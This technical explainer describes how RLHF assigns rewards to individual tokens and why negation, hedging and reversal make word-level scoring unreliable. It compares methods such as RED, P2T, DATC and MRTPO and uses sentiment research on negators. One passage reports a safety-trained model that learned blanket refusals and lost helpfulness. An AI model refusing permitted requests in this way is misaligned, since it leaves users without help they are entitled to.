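# How negation, hedging and reversal undermine per-token reward assignment

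## Scoring words and scoring whole responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to give answers that people prefer. Usually, people compare whole answers, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and training makes the language model more likely to write answers that score well. Some methods instead give each word, or piece of a word, its own reward. This can speed up learning, but the worth of a statement is not the sum of the worth of its words. For example, "not good" is a criticism even though it contains the word "good". The mismatch is clearest in negation of this sort, hedging ("this may be wrong") and reversal ("the plot is thin, but the film is a joy"). A language model needs these constructions whenever it declines a request, admits doubt or takes back a mistake.

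### From a response to a score

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and in English it averages about three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries in Meta's Llama 3 models and about 256,000 in Google's Gemma models, according to *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until a special token ends the response. Earlier tokens are never changed, so the model can correct a mistake only in the text that follows it.

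To tell good responses from bad ones, developers train a reward model, which takes a request and a response and returns a number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. Judges see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Developers then fit a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, and adjust it until the chosen response tends to score higher than the rejected one. If the two responses score a and b, the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first is

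1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. The predicted chance rises to 73% for a response that scores one point higher than the other, and to 88% for one that scores two points higher. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own.

The judges never mark which words decided their choice. The reward model usually produces its score at the last token, after it has processed every "not" and "but" in the response. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, by Zhou, Ji and colleagues, defines this response-level reward as the model's score at the token that ends the response and zero at every earlier token.

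### From a score to token probabilities

Reinforcement learning turns the score into a change in the language model. The model writes several responses to a request, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm alters the language model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour. Lambert gives the core of the calculation as

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(token | text so far).

Here θ stands for the parameters and π for the probability that the model gives to the token. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the direction to move the parameters to make this token more likely after this text. The number Ψ sets how far to move them, and whether to make the token more or less likely.

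Most current algorithms set Ψ to the advantage, which is how much better an output did than expected. A positive advantage makes the output more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves its likelihood unchanged. In one of Lambert's examples, two responses score 3 and 1. Their average is 2, so their advantages are +1 and −1. Algorithms such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which also divides by the spread of the scores, copy the response's advantage to every token in it, so a comma in the better response gets the same advantage as the word that determined the answer.

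A response-level reward raises or lowers the probability of every token in a response together. If a token appears as often in good responses as in bad ones, its probability is raised about as often as it is lowered, and over many samples these changes largely cancel. If a token improves responses, its probability is raised more often than it is lowered. So if the reward model judges whole responses well, a response-level reward changes token probabilities in the right direction on average. Its weakness is noise, because any one sample gives very little information about any one token.

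### Why researchers want more than one score

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each token contributed to the final score, and it gets harder as responses get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, gives response lengths from about 500 tokens for an easy mathematics problem to more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem. An agent that browses the web or edits code over dozens of turns can go through 100,000 tokens or more before it is scored. If it fails because of one wrong command on its third turn, the dozens of sensible actions that followed get the same penalty.

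*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that marking a response right or wrong provides about one bit of information, however long the response is, while ordinary training on example text provides some information in every token. For responses of a few thousand tokens, ordinary training therefore provides about a thousand times as much information per token. One of the company's experiments used 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the entire training run provided at most 320,000 bits.

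Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) say in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* that giving a whole response a single score makes updates vary more from sample to sample, and that the model needs more samples to learn the same thing. The obvious remedy is per-token rewards, which give each token its own score or its own share of the response's score.

There is some evidence that the remedy works. Zhou and colleagues trained models to respond safely to dangerous questions. With an ordinary reward model, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to give blanket refusals, and its average helpfulness, as scored by a separate model, fell from −2.65 to −12.23. The researchers then built a reward model that produces token rewards. When they added these rewards up into one score per response, helpfulness was −8.22. When they applied them token by token, helpfulness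 was −4.03, and the model's safety win rate against its starting point, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 0.64 to 0.81. This comparison is cleaner than most because both runs used the same reward model and differed in where the reward was applied, but it covers only small models and one dataset.

More signal is not always better, though. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, argues that a single score carries few bits but that all of them concern what the developer wants, whereas most of the many bits in ordinary text prediction concern something else. By the same test, hundreds of per-token scores for each response help if they track what each token did for the answer. If the scores are systematically wrong, the errors do not cancel over many samples as noise does, and the model learns them.

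Judging whether a token's score is right requires a definition of credit, and Zhang offers a strict one. A token's credit is the difference in expected final reward between continuing the response from the token the model wrote and continuing it from a substitute, with the preceding text held fixed. A different substitute, or a different way of finishing the response, gives a different quantity, and Zhang warns against calling all of them "credit" without saying which one is meant. All of these quantities measure a token's consequences, not how pleasant or unpleasant the word is.

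Yin and colleagues also point out that many tokens mean very little by themselves. Llama 3.1's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, has entries such as "Brit", "neo" and "redd", whose meaning depends on the tokens that come next. Negation can be affected too, because some tokenizers split "can't" into "can" and "'t", and a refusal then reads as an offer of help until the second token.

### Three responses

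Suppose someone asks how to build a bomb, and the model replies, "I can't help you build a bomb; it could kill people." Scored word by word, this reply looks bad. "Can't" is unhelpful, "bomb" and "kill" are among the worst words a response could contain, and only "help" looks good, even though the model is refusing to help. Read as a whole, the reply is a sound refusal that gives a reason. Under Zhang's definition of credit, "can't" deserves a great deal, because changing it to "can" would probably turn the response into bomb-making instructions. "Kill" deserves almost no credit, good or bad, since the response would hardly change if the word were "injure".

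The next request is for the kind of tree that lives longest, and the reply is "Probably the bristlecone pine, but I may be wrong." The useful content is the name of the tree. "Probably" and "may" weaken the claim, and "wrong", read on its own, suggests failure. A judge who reads the whole line sees a correct answer from a speaker who is open about the chance of error. The example is based on a real comparison that Yin and colleagues reproduce from their training data. The winning response first said there was no scientific consensus, then offered the bristlecone pine as the likely answer. The losing response discussed climate and soil in general terms and named no tree. The hedging did not stop the better answer from winning, though nothing in the comparison suggests that it helped. A judge might well mark down the caveat on a question where the model has no reason for doubt.

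The last example is arithmetic. Asked for 17 times 6, the model writes, "17 times 6 is 112. No, that's wrong: it is 102." The words "no" and "wrong" sound negative, but they are part of the correction. The error is "112", which sounds as neutral as any other number. Scoring the response word by word therefore penalizes the correction and misses the error, while a checker that looks only at the final answer gives full marks.

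Giving the response full marks is also a problem, because a response-level reward then reinforces "112" along with everything else. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) use this situation to argue for token-level signals in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*. In their example, a model makes a mistake and later reaches the right answer, and a single outcome score credits the mistake and the correction equally. Their method estimates the chance that the response will succeed at each token, which gives the mistake a negative advantage and the correction a positive one. For example, a mistake that cuts the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to 0.2 has an advantage of −0.3.

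So a per-token reward does not have to be based on words in isolation. In a worked example from Zhou and colleagues, a request for bomb-making advice gets the reply "Making bombs is unsafe", and every token in the reply, including "bombs" and "unsafe", receives the full positive reward. The size of the risk of a mismatch like the one in the three responses depends on how a method computes its token scores.

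### Sentiment as evidence, and where it stops

Measuring how much the judgment of a whole response differs from the judgments of its parts requires both kinds of judgment, made by the same kind of judge on the same scale. The data used to train reward models rarely meet this requirement, because judges compare whole responses or, for some mathematical work, grade whole steps of reasoning.

Sentiment researchers, who study whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, have asked people to rate single words, short phrases and full sentences on one scale. The best-known collection of these ratings, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, uses sentences from film reviews. Because the ratings share a scale, the effect of "not" can be measured by subtracting the rating of "good" from the rating of "not good".

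Christian and colleagues used ten reward models to score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. In the rankings they print, words for violence such as "massacres" are near the very bottom. A low score is right for "massacres" as an answer to that question. The result shows that a reward model can respond to a word's ugly meaning, but leaves open whether the same word also lowers the score of a sentence that puts it to good use.

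The most serious limit of the analogy is that sentiment and reward measure different things. Sentiment is praise or blame of a subject, such as a film or a phone, while reward is the quality of an answer to a request. The sign of a sentiment rating therefore doesn't determine the sign of a reward. "This drug does not work and can damage the liver" is strongly negative about the drug, but if it is true, it may be exactly what a patient needed to hear. The bomb refusal would rate as negative on any sentiment scale but deserves a high reward. The corrected sum expresses no attitude to anything except its own first half.

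Reward also depends on the request, unlike sentiment. "I can't help with that" has the same tone whether the user asked for bomb-making instructions or a cake recipe, but it is a good answer to the first request and useless to someone who wants the recipe.

Sentiment ratings provide only limited evidence about rewards. They can show whether adding or averaging word scores recovers the judgment of a sentence, and how large the error is when the sentence contains "not", "may" or "but". If simple addition fails for film reviews, where the scale runs plainly from bad to good, it would probably also fail for rewards, where the target is harder to define. This is an inference that only experiments on reward models can settle.

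Word order further complicates the inference. A person who rates the word "kill" in isolation has no context, whereas most systems that assign token rewards run a model over the request and the text so far. When such a model scores "kill" in the bomb refusal, its input already includes "I can't help you". This helps with negation, which English usually puts before the words it governs. But a reversal comes after the words it retracts, so at the token "112", a model that processes text only from left to right can at best estimate the chance that "No, that's wrong" will follow.

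## How rewards are given to single tokens

A token's reward can reflect a "not" or a "No, that's wrong" only if its calculation includes those words. Token-scoring methods differ widely in how much of the response they include. Some learn from labels on individual words. Others take the difference between the scores of successive prefixes, divide the final score among tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, estimate each token's influence on the score, or compare the probabilities two models give the token.

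### What counts as a per-token reward

For a response of T tokens, a per-token reward is a list of numbers r₁, r₂, …, r_T, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to maximize their sum. A response-level reward is zero for every token except the last. Per-token methods also assign rewards to the earlier tokens, and some can give one token a positive reward and the next a negative one.

Training usually already includes a small penalty at each token, which developers subtract to keep the language model close to a reference model, often the version from before reinforcement learning. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this penalty carries no information about how to get a better score.

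A step reward is coarser than a per-token reward because a process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning and gives every token in the step that score. In the corrected sum, "17 times 6 is 112" and "No, that's wrong: it is 102" could count as two steps, and a good process reward model would give the mistake a low score and the correction a high one. But it could not give two words in the same step different scores. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a step can contain hundreds or thousands of tokens.

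Some methods keep the response's advantage and change only how strongly it acts on each token. If the response has advantage A, token t gets w_t · A, where the weight w_t is positive. If A is +1 and two tokens have weights of 0.5 and 2, training pushes both to become more likely, the second four times as strongly as the first. Positive weights therefore cannot penalize the "can't" in a well-scored refusal, or "112" in a response that scores well because it ends with the right answer.

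### Learning from marked words

The most direct way to get local rewards is to have people mark the good and bad parts of a response. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) argues for this because a single score gives little guidance on a long answer, and because people find it hard to compare two answers that have different mixtures of faults. Marking the location and type of each fault avoids that comparison. According to *SCAR* (2025), a later paper on dividing up rewards, human labels on stretches of text led to better models than scores for whole responses. But training a reward model for single tokens would require people to mark an enormous amount of text, which Wu and colleagues consider too expensive.

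*TLCR* (2024), whose name stands for Token-Level Continuous Reward, describes a way to get the labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 instead. The researchers started with pairs of responses in which people had preferred one and rejected the other. GPT-4 edited the rejected response as little as possible to bring it up to the standard of the preferred one. Tokens that the edit removed or replaced counted as negative, tokens that it put in counted as positive, and the rest were neutral. The researchers then trained a model on these labels to estimate the probability D that a token is positive, given the prompt and the text before the token. The reward is

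r_t = 2D − 1,

so a token with D = 0.9 gets 0.8, and a token with D = 0.5 gets nothing. Because the model's input includes the preceding text, "good" can get one score after "very" and another after "not". Words that come later have no effect.

Under this labelling rule, whether an error is penalized depends on how GPT-4 phrases the correction. Suppose a rejected response contains "this mushroom is safe" and GPT-4 corrects it by inserting "not". The "not" gets a positive label, but no word in the false original gets a negative one, because the edit removed nothing. If GPT-4 had replaced "safe" with "poisonous" instead, "safe" would have received a negative label.

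The method worked well for its time. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the model scored 5.04 with continuous token rewards, 4.89 with fixed token rewards of +1, 0 and −1, and 4.68 with response-level rewards. GPT-4 both edited the responses used in training and judged the results, which might have favoured the method, but human judges also preferred it. When five people chose among four models' answers to 100 prompts, the model with continuous token rewards won 45% of the votes. Access to GPT-4's edits does not explain the gain, since a model trained on the edited responses with response-level rewards scored only 4.21 on MT-Bench.

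The researchers also tried removing either the negative or the positive rewards. Without negative rewards, responses grew longer, because each additional positive token raised the total. Without positive rewards, responses got shorter, because an additional token could only lower the total. In both cases the model drifted much further from its starting point. Per-token rewards therefore also influence length, and scores that are generally too high or too low can change how much a model writes even if they rank the tokens correctly.

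### Subtracting one prefix score from the next

An ordinary reward model can supply token scores without any new labels. Running its calculation at every token, instead of only at the last, gives a prefix score for each point in the response. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, reward each token by the change it makes:

r_t = R(prompt, y₁ … y_t) − R(prompt, y₁ … y_{t−1}).

R is the reward model's score for the tokens so far, y₁ … y_t. Each token's reward is the change in R when that token is added, so a token that raises the score from 0.2 to 0.7 gets 0.5. In the paper's example, someone asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the response begins with "Yes". "Yes" gets the largest reward because it answers the question, while the words after it get smaller positive or negative rewards.

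The differences add up to the final score minus the score of the bare prompt. The prompt's score is the same for every response to it, so the ranking of whole responses doesn't change. In theory, the best possible language model therefore stays the same, and only the path training takes to it changes. Li and colleagues also argue that the division of credit need not be perfect. They added random noise to the token rewards, as large as the rewards' own spread, and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total correct. Training still beat the response-level baseline. This suggests that training can tolerate random errors, but it is weak evidence about systematic ones, such as a score that drops whenever the word "kill" appears.

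The reward for a token depends on the prompt and the response up to and including that token. A later reversal therefore doesn't change the rewards of the words it overturns. It changes the prefix score when it appears, so the reversal itself gets the credit or blame. This assumes that the reward model scores prefixes sensibly, although it was trained only on complete responses.

The gains vary with the task and the model. In question answering, Meta's original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached an average reward of 3.48, compared with 1.46 with ordinary PPO. GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the starting model 59.5% of the time, up from 33.5%. With Llama 3, wins rose from 38% to 44.5%, but losses rose almost as much, from 25.5% to 31.5%. In summarizing Reddit posts, LLaMA's wins rose from 56.5% to 65.5%, while Llama 3's hardly changed.

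The paper's safety experiments are the most relevant to refusals. The share of safe responses rose in four of five settings, by up to 7 percentage points, and fell from 44% to 37% in the fifth. Li and colleagues do not expect the method to help much with mathematics or programming without specialized data, because it does not score reasoning steps accurately.

### Dividing the score by attention

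Reward models are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models. A transformer combines information from different tokens by means of attention weights, which set how much each token contributes at a given point. Chan and colleagues take the weights from the reward model's last layer at the moment it produces the final score, and rescale them so that the weights of the response tokens add up to one. Each token's reward is its share of the final score:

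r_t = α_t · R,

where α_t is the token's attention weight and R is the score of the complete response. If the response scores 6, a token with a weight of 0.1 gets 0.6.

These weights come from a pass over the finished response, so a "but" in the last sentence can affect the reward of a word in the first. But attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the final score. Chan and colleagues list this as a limitation, because good and bad parts of a response get the same treatment. If a correction scores well, "112" gets a positive reward, which may be large if the reward model gives it a lot of attention.

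In one of their experiments, they trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write positive film reviews. The reward was based on how strongly a sentiment classifier leaned towards "positive". The average reward during training was 8.32 with per-token rewards and 7.21 with the baseline, which gave the score only at the end. With per-token rewards, the model also reached the baseline's best level in fewer than half the steps. They did not look at negated phrases separately, so it is unclear whether the model learned to write "not bad" or just avoided "bad".

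On Reddit summaries the gain was within the margin of error. In dialogue the average reward rose from 5.78 to 6.55, but giving every token an equal share of the score already produced 6.44, so most of the improvement came from spreading the reward out and little from weighting tokens differently. On film reviews, equal shares did worse than a single final reward, so the attention weights helped there.

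The method did not work in every later test. When Li and colleagues tried it on question answering, LLaMA's average reward was −0.43, compared with 1.46 under ordinary PPO, and Llama 3 finished with roughly the same reward it had started with. They suspect that attention weights do not fully capture what determines the score. *SCAR* also describes attention as a heuristic stand-in for importance, and proposes using Shapley values from game theory instead. These credit each stretch of text with the average change in score when it is added to different combinations of the other stretches.

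### Estimating a token's influence

A more explicit way to find out what a token contributes is to take it away. Wu and colleagues call their method Process-to-Token, or P2T, and define a token's influence as

I_i = R(response) − R(response with token i replaced by a blank).

If blanking out "102" lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, its influence is 0.6. P2T keeps the rest of the text as it is, whereas Zhang's definition of credit lets the model write a new continuation after the substitute. Blanking out "can't" in the bomb refusal therefore leaves the rest of the refusal in place, and the bomb-making instructions that "can" might have led to never appear.

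Running the reward model again for every token would take too long, so the method uses an approximation. The reward model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. Its gradient gives the rate at which the score changes as that vector changes, and the influence is roughly

I_i ≈ ∇R · (e_i − e_blank),

where e_i is the token's vector and e_blank is the blank's. One forward and one backward pass through the model produce the estimate for all tokens at once. The estimate is a straight-line extrapolation, most accurate for small changes, and swapping one word for a blank is not necessarily small.

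The influences then divide up the score of a reasoning step. If the step scores R_s, each of its tokens gets

r_i = R_s + η · w_i · R_s, with w_i = |I_i| / (sum of |I_j| over the step).

The constant η is 0.5 by default. In a step that scores 0.8, a token with half of the total influence gets 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0, and a token with no influence gets 0.8. In a step that scores −0.8, the same tokens get −1.0 and −0.8. A token's reward always has the same sign as its step's score and is at most 1.5 times as large in magnitude. Training adds this reward to the advantage of the whole response.

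The formula uses the absolute value of the influence, so a token that lowered a good step's score gets as large a bonus as one that raised it by the same amount. Wu and colleagues also tested a version that kept the sign, which averaged 52.6% accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for magnitudes alone. They suggest that this is because positive and negative terms do not balance within a step. Unreliable signs would produce the same result, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. The best version of the method therefore ignores the sign, which is the information a negator is most likely to change.

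The process reward model scores a step when the step ends, so a token's influence depends on everything up to that point, including later words in the same step but not later steps. This helps with the corrected sum, because "112" is scored before the correction appears.

Adding P2T to GRPO training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME24, the 2024 problems from a demanding American school mathematics competition, from 28.8% to 40.3%. The model's average on the seven benchmarks rose from 48.0% to 53.8%. Step rewards alone raised it to 50.6%, so slightly more than half of the gain came from distinguishing between tokens within a step. P2T also beat GRPO in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark in the main comparison, which covered text and images.

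The choice of blank affected the average. It was 53.8% with padding, a filler token that almost never occurs inside a response. With the marker that ends a turn in a conversation, it was 50.3%, no better than with step rewards alone. Wu and colleagues think this marker affects the reward model's judgment of whether the response is complete, so inserting it does more than remove a word.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use gradients for a different estimate. Their method, DATC, predicts whether the change that GRPO is about to make at a token would raise the reward. It starts with the scores from which the language model computed its probabilities for the next token. The reward model's gradient supplies a direction, g_t, in which to move these scores to get a higher reward. A second direction, k_t, makes the token that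 the model actually wrote more likely. Their inner product,

d_t = g_t · k_t,

is positive if making the token more likely should raise the reward, and negative if it should lower it. DATC turns these values into weights:

w_t = T · softmax(A · d_t / τ).

T is the number of tokens, A is the response's advantage, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. The softmax function converts any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, and multiplying these shares by T gives positive weights that average one. For example, if a two-token response has an advantage of +1, τ = 1, and d values of +1 and −1, the weights are about 1.76 and 0.24. The second token should lower the reward, but it still becomes more likely, only by less than the first.

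The gradient comes from the score of the complete response, so every weight can reflect later text. In one example from the paper, a user asks which search engine fits the initials P, D and A, and the response chooses Google without good evidence. The response has a negative advantage, and "Google" gets an especially large weight, which concentrates the penalty on the unsupported guess.

Hu and colleagues also tested DATC on general instructions, which are closer to everyday chatbot use than competition mathematics is. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of automatically judged comparisons. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without prior instruction training, the win rate was 37.4% with GRPO and 49.6% with DATC. For the instruction-trained version, it rose from 72.8% to 73.7%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. For an instruction-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama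 3.1 model, it rose from 21.6% to 27.1%.

Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response reduced the first Qwen model's win rate to 32.6%, below plain GRPO. Keeping only the sizes of the two directions and ignoring whether they agreed reduced it to 1.5%. P2T, by contrast, did better without signs. This may be because P2T makes only mild adjustments, while DATC's largest weight can be 16 times its smallest, so misplaced emphasis does more damage.

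In the same experiments, P2T scored 36.4%, about level with GRPO, and RED scored 13.2%, far below it. These results cover one starting model and come from the developers of a competing method, and P2T was designed around step scores for reasoning. They still suggest that a gain on one type of task may not carry over to another.

### Comparing probabilities

Token rewards can also come from the language model's own probabilities. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that a model trained this way contains a reward for every token:

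r_t = β · log [π(y_t | text so far) / π_ref(y_t | text so far)].

Here π is the trained model's probability for the token, π_ref is the reference model's, and β is a constant that sets the scale. With β = 0.1, a token gets about +0.07 if its probability has doubled and about −0.07 if it has halved. The "text so far" includes the prompt and all response tokens before the current one, but nothing after it.

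Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can reproduce the preferences between whole responses that any per-token reward would imply. The training data determine how closely the learned rewards match each token's true contribution. As evidence that the right tokens get the credit, the researchers offer an illustration. A Reddit user had posted about asking for $38,000 to $45,000 in an interview for an entry-level job and being offered $38,000. The researchers altered a correct summary of the post to say that the offer was $250,000 and the job was in management. The token rewards changed mainly at the two errors. The words "250" and "management" are not wrong in themselves, so the scores must have depended on the post.

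PRIME and SPRO use such ratios directly in reinforcement learning. PRIME trains an additional reward model during the process, while SPRO compares the language model being trained with a reference model. Wu and colleagues compared both methods with P2T on six mathematics and programming benchmarks, where GRPO averaged 33.5%, PRIME 36.0%, SPRO 38.4% and P2T 40.7%. Wu and colleagues object that SPRO's reward measures how far the model has moved from the reference, not whether a reasoning step is correct.

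*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MRTPO, a method for tasks with several automatic checks, each with its own reward. A database query, for instance, might have to follow a format, run without errors and return the right result. The model processes its finished response once with the information behind all the checks in the prompt, and again with the information for one check removed. A position where its predictions change a lot counts as relevant to that check.

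MRTPO measures the change with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and at most 1. Unlike a log-probability ratio, this distance has no sign. It also compares predictions for a position before the token there is added, so it doesn't depend on which token the model wrote. With q_t as the distance, the weight for one check is

w_t = 0.5 + 0.5 · q_t / (average q over the response).

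Each token's advantage is the sum of the checks' advantages, each multiplied by that check's weight for the token. Suppose a query has an advantage of +1 for format and −1 for its result. A token with twice the average relevance to the result and none to the format gets 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × (−1) = −1. A formatting token with the opposite pattern gets +1. If the two advantages were spread evenly, they would cancel at every token. So tokens in the same response can get opposite signs when the checks disagree, even though all the weights are positive.

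In one of the paper's examples, a query runs but uses "greater than or equal to" where it needed "greater than". MRTPO assigns most of the penalty to that comparison, which, like a negator, is short but changes the meaning of the text around it. The prompt included the correct query, which helped MRTPO find the error. This gives the model hindsight even though it processes the response from left to right.

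Average accuracy on database queries rose from 67.3% to 68.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6% to 73.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with a baseline that spreads each advantage evenly. Shuffling the weights removed this gain. On IFBench, which tests instructions with constraints absent from training, the gains were 2.4 and 3.2 percentage points. In tool use, the final results were close, but learning was faster. After ten training steps, a small model produced the required format in 97% of test cases, against 2% for the baseline. Zhai and colleagues have not yet tested rewards based on another language model's judgment, which would usually be needed to reward a good caveat or refusal.

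### What the scores take into account

| Method | Text that affects a token's score | Can tokens in one response get opposite signs? | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TLCR* | Prompt and text up to the token | Yes | Dialogue |
| RED, from Li and colleagues | Prompt and text up to the token | Yes | Questions, summaries, safety |
| Attention shares, from Chan and colleagues | Whole response | No | Film reviews, summaries, dialogue |
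| P2T, from Wu and colleagues | Text up to the end of the step | Yes, in different steps | Mostly mathematics, some images and code |
| DATC, from Hu and colleagues | Whole response | No | General instructions |
| DPO ratios, from Rafailov and colleagues | Prompt and text up to the token | Yes | Summaries, by illustration |
| MRTPO, from Zhai and colleagues | Earlier text and information from the checks | Yes, if the checks disagree | Database queries, instructions, tool use |

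The signs in the table refer to the rewards or weighted advantages that each method produces. PPO processes rewards further before updating the model, so a positive reward in PPO does not always mean a positive advantage.

None of these methods scores a token in isolation, so the simplest objection to per-token rewards, that they miss the "not" in "not good", does not automatically apply. It does apply to a fixed list of word scores, and to any model that behaves like one despite having the context available. The experiments do not show whether reward models behave this way, because none reports separate results for negated, hedged or reversed statements.

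Reversals are harder to handle. Three of the methods cannot use a later "but" when they score the praise it overturns. Attention shares and DATC can, but they give all tokens in a response rewards of the same sign, so they can put more or less emphasis on a retracted claim but cannot penalize the claim and reward the retraction.

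## Negation: how strongly and how far it changes meaning

All the methods in the table can take a "not" as input when it comes before the token they score. But to score "good" correctly in "not good", a model must also get both the strength of the negation and the words it applies to right. No simple rule determines either. The best measurements come from sentiment research, where people have rated the same words with and without a negator (a word such as "not", "never" or "cannot").

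### Ratings for every part of a sentence

*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, built from 11,855 sentences in film reviews. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, split each sentence into smaller and smaller phrases, down to single words, producing 215,154 phrases in total. Three people rated each phrase on a 25-position slider from very negative to very positive. They saw the phrases in random order, without the surrounding sentences, so the text that followed a phrase could not influence its rating.

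One reviewer complains that a film "doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor". The words after "doesn't" are favourable on their own, but "doesn't" makes the whole phrase negative.

Most sentences are easier than this. Naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence and ignores word order, correctly labelled 81.8% of whole sentences as positive or negative, with neutral sentences left out. The best model in the study reached 85.4%. In film reviews, then, the sentiment of the individual words usually matches that of the sentence. For the same reason, a reward that only added up word scores would probably seem accurate on most responses.

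The best model was a recursive neural tensor network. It represents each word as a list of numbers and combines the lists two at a time, following the parse, until one list stands for the whole sentence. For two lists b and c, the combined list is

p = f([b, c]ᵀ V [b, c] + W [b, c]).

The first term multiplies the numbers in b and c by one another, so one word can directly change what the other contributes. The second term is a weighted sum of the same numbers, and the function f keeps the result between −1 and 1. Multiplication matters because "not" lowers the rating of "good" and raises the rating of "bad". If a model could only add, "not" would have to contribute the same amount to "not good" and "not bad", and no single amount would be right for both. Negation is therefore an interaction, meaning that the combined effect of two words differs from the sum of their separate effects.

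Socher and colleagues tested models on 21 positive sentences and their negations, such as "I liked every single minute of this film" and "I didn't like a single minute of this film". A model passed on a pair if its classification changed from positive to negative. The tensor network passed on 15 of the 21 pairs (71.4%). A version of Naive Bayes that also used pairs of neighbouring words, and so could learn "not good" as a unit, passed on 4 (19.0%).

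Yet the word-pair model labelled 83.1% of whole sentences correctly, only about two percentage points below the tensor network, so overall accuracy barely reflected how differently the two models handled negation. The benchmark gains reported for per-token rewards are also averages of this kind, so a method could do well on them and still mishandle "not".

A second test negated negative sentences, for instance turning "It's just incredibly dull" into "It's definitely not dull". The tensor network scored 81.8% and the word-pair model 27.3%. The standard was lower in this test, because a model passed if negation made its output any less negative, even if its label stayed the same. A model whose output shifted at random would therefore pass about half the time. For "not dull", the tensor network's label changed only from negative to neutral.

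### Reversing or shifting

Researchers have long used two rules of thumb for the strength of negation. Let s(w) be the rating of a word or phrase, with zero as neutral. The reversing hypothesis keeps the size of the rating and changes its sign:

s(not w) = −s(w).

The shifting hypothesis moves the rating towards the other side by a fixed amount C:

s(not w) = s(w) − C if s(w) is positive, and s(w) + C if it is negative.

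The rules differ most for very strong and very mild words. Suppose "superb" has a rating of 0.9, "decent" has 0.3, and C is 0.8. Under reversal, "not superb" gets −0.9 and "not decent" gets −0.3, so "not superb" is much harsher. Under shifting, "not superb" gets +0.1 and "not decent" gets −0.5, so "not decent" is harsher.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*, fitted both rules to the treebank. They collected 2,261 cases in which a negator combined with a phrase, used 1,845 of them to set constants such as C, and tested the predictions on the other 416. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference from the human rating was 0.148 for reversal, 0.145 for shifting and 0.280 for random guesses. Either rule therefore removes only about half of the error of random guessing, and its predictions are still off by an average of three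 or four positions on the raters' slider.

Zhu and colleagues then extended the shifting rule with a separate constant for each negator, and for positive and negative phrases, which reduced the average error to 0.139. The tensor network, whose input includes the negated words, reduced it to 0.110. Knowing which negator is present therefore helps a little, and knowing what it negates helps considerably more. Some of the benefit came from phrases in the training data, since the extended shifting rule's error fell to 0.122 when it could look up their ratings.

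People have trouble using a slider consistently, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, showed them four terms at a time and asked which was the most positive and which the most negative. A term's score is the proportion of times people chose it as most positive minus the proportion of times they chose it as most negative, so scores range from −1 to 1. Ten people answered each question, and scores calculated from two halves of the answers had a correlation of 0.98. The smallest difference in score that people reliably noticed was about 0.07.

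On this scale, negators lowered the scores of positive words by 0.93 on average and raised those of negative words by 0.79. Of 265 negated phrases with a positive word, 264 scored lower than the word alone, and all 71 with a negative word scored higher. No other group of modifiers had nearly as strong an effect, and modal verbs such as "might" shifted the scores of positive words only about a third as far.

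The size of the change was much less regular. Most negators lowered positive words by 0.8 to 1.0 points and raised negative words by 0.7 to 0.9. "Cannot" lowered positive words by 1.03, "may not" by 0.76 and "never" by 0.65. Negation moved strong words further than mild ones, which contradicts a fixed shift, but it didn't move them as far as reversal would.

Even the same negator can affect words with similar scores differently. The table compares three "never" phrases from Kiritchenko and Mohammad with each rule's predictions. The shift used here is the average for "never" over the seven positive words tested with it.

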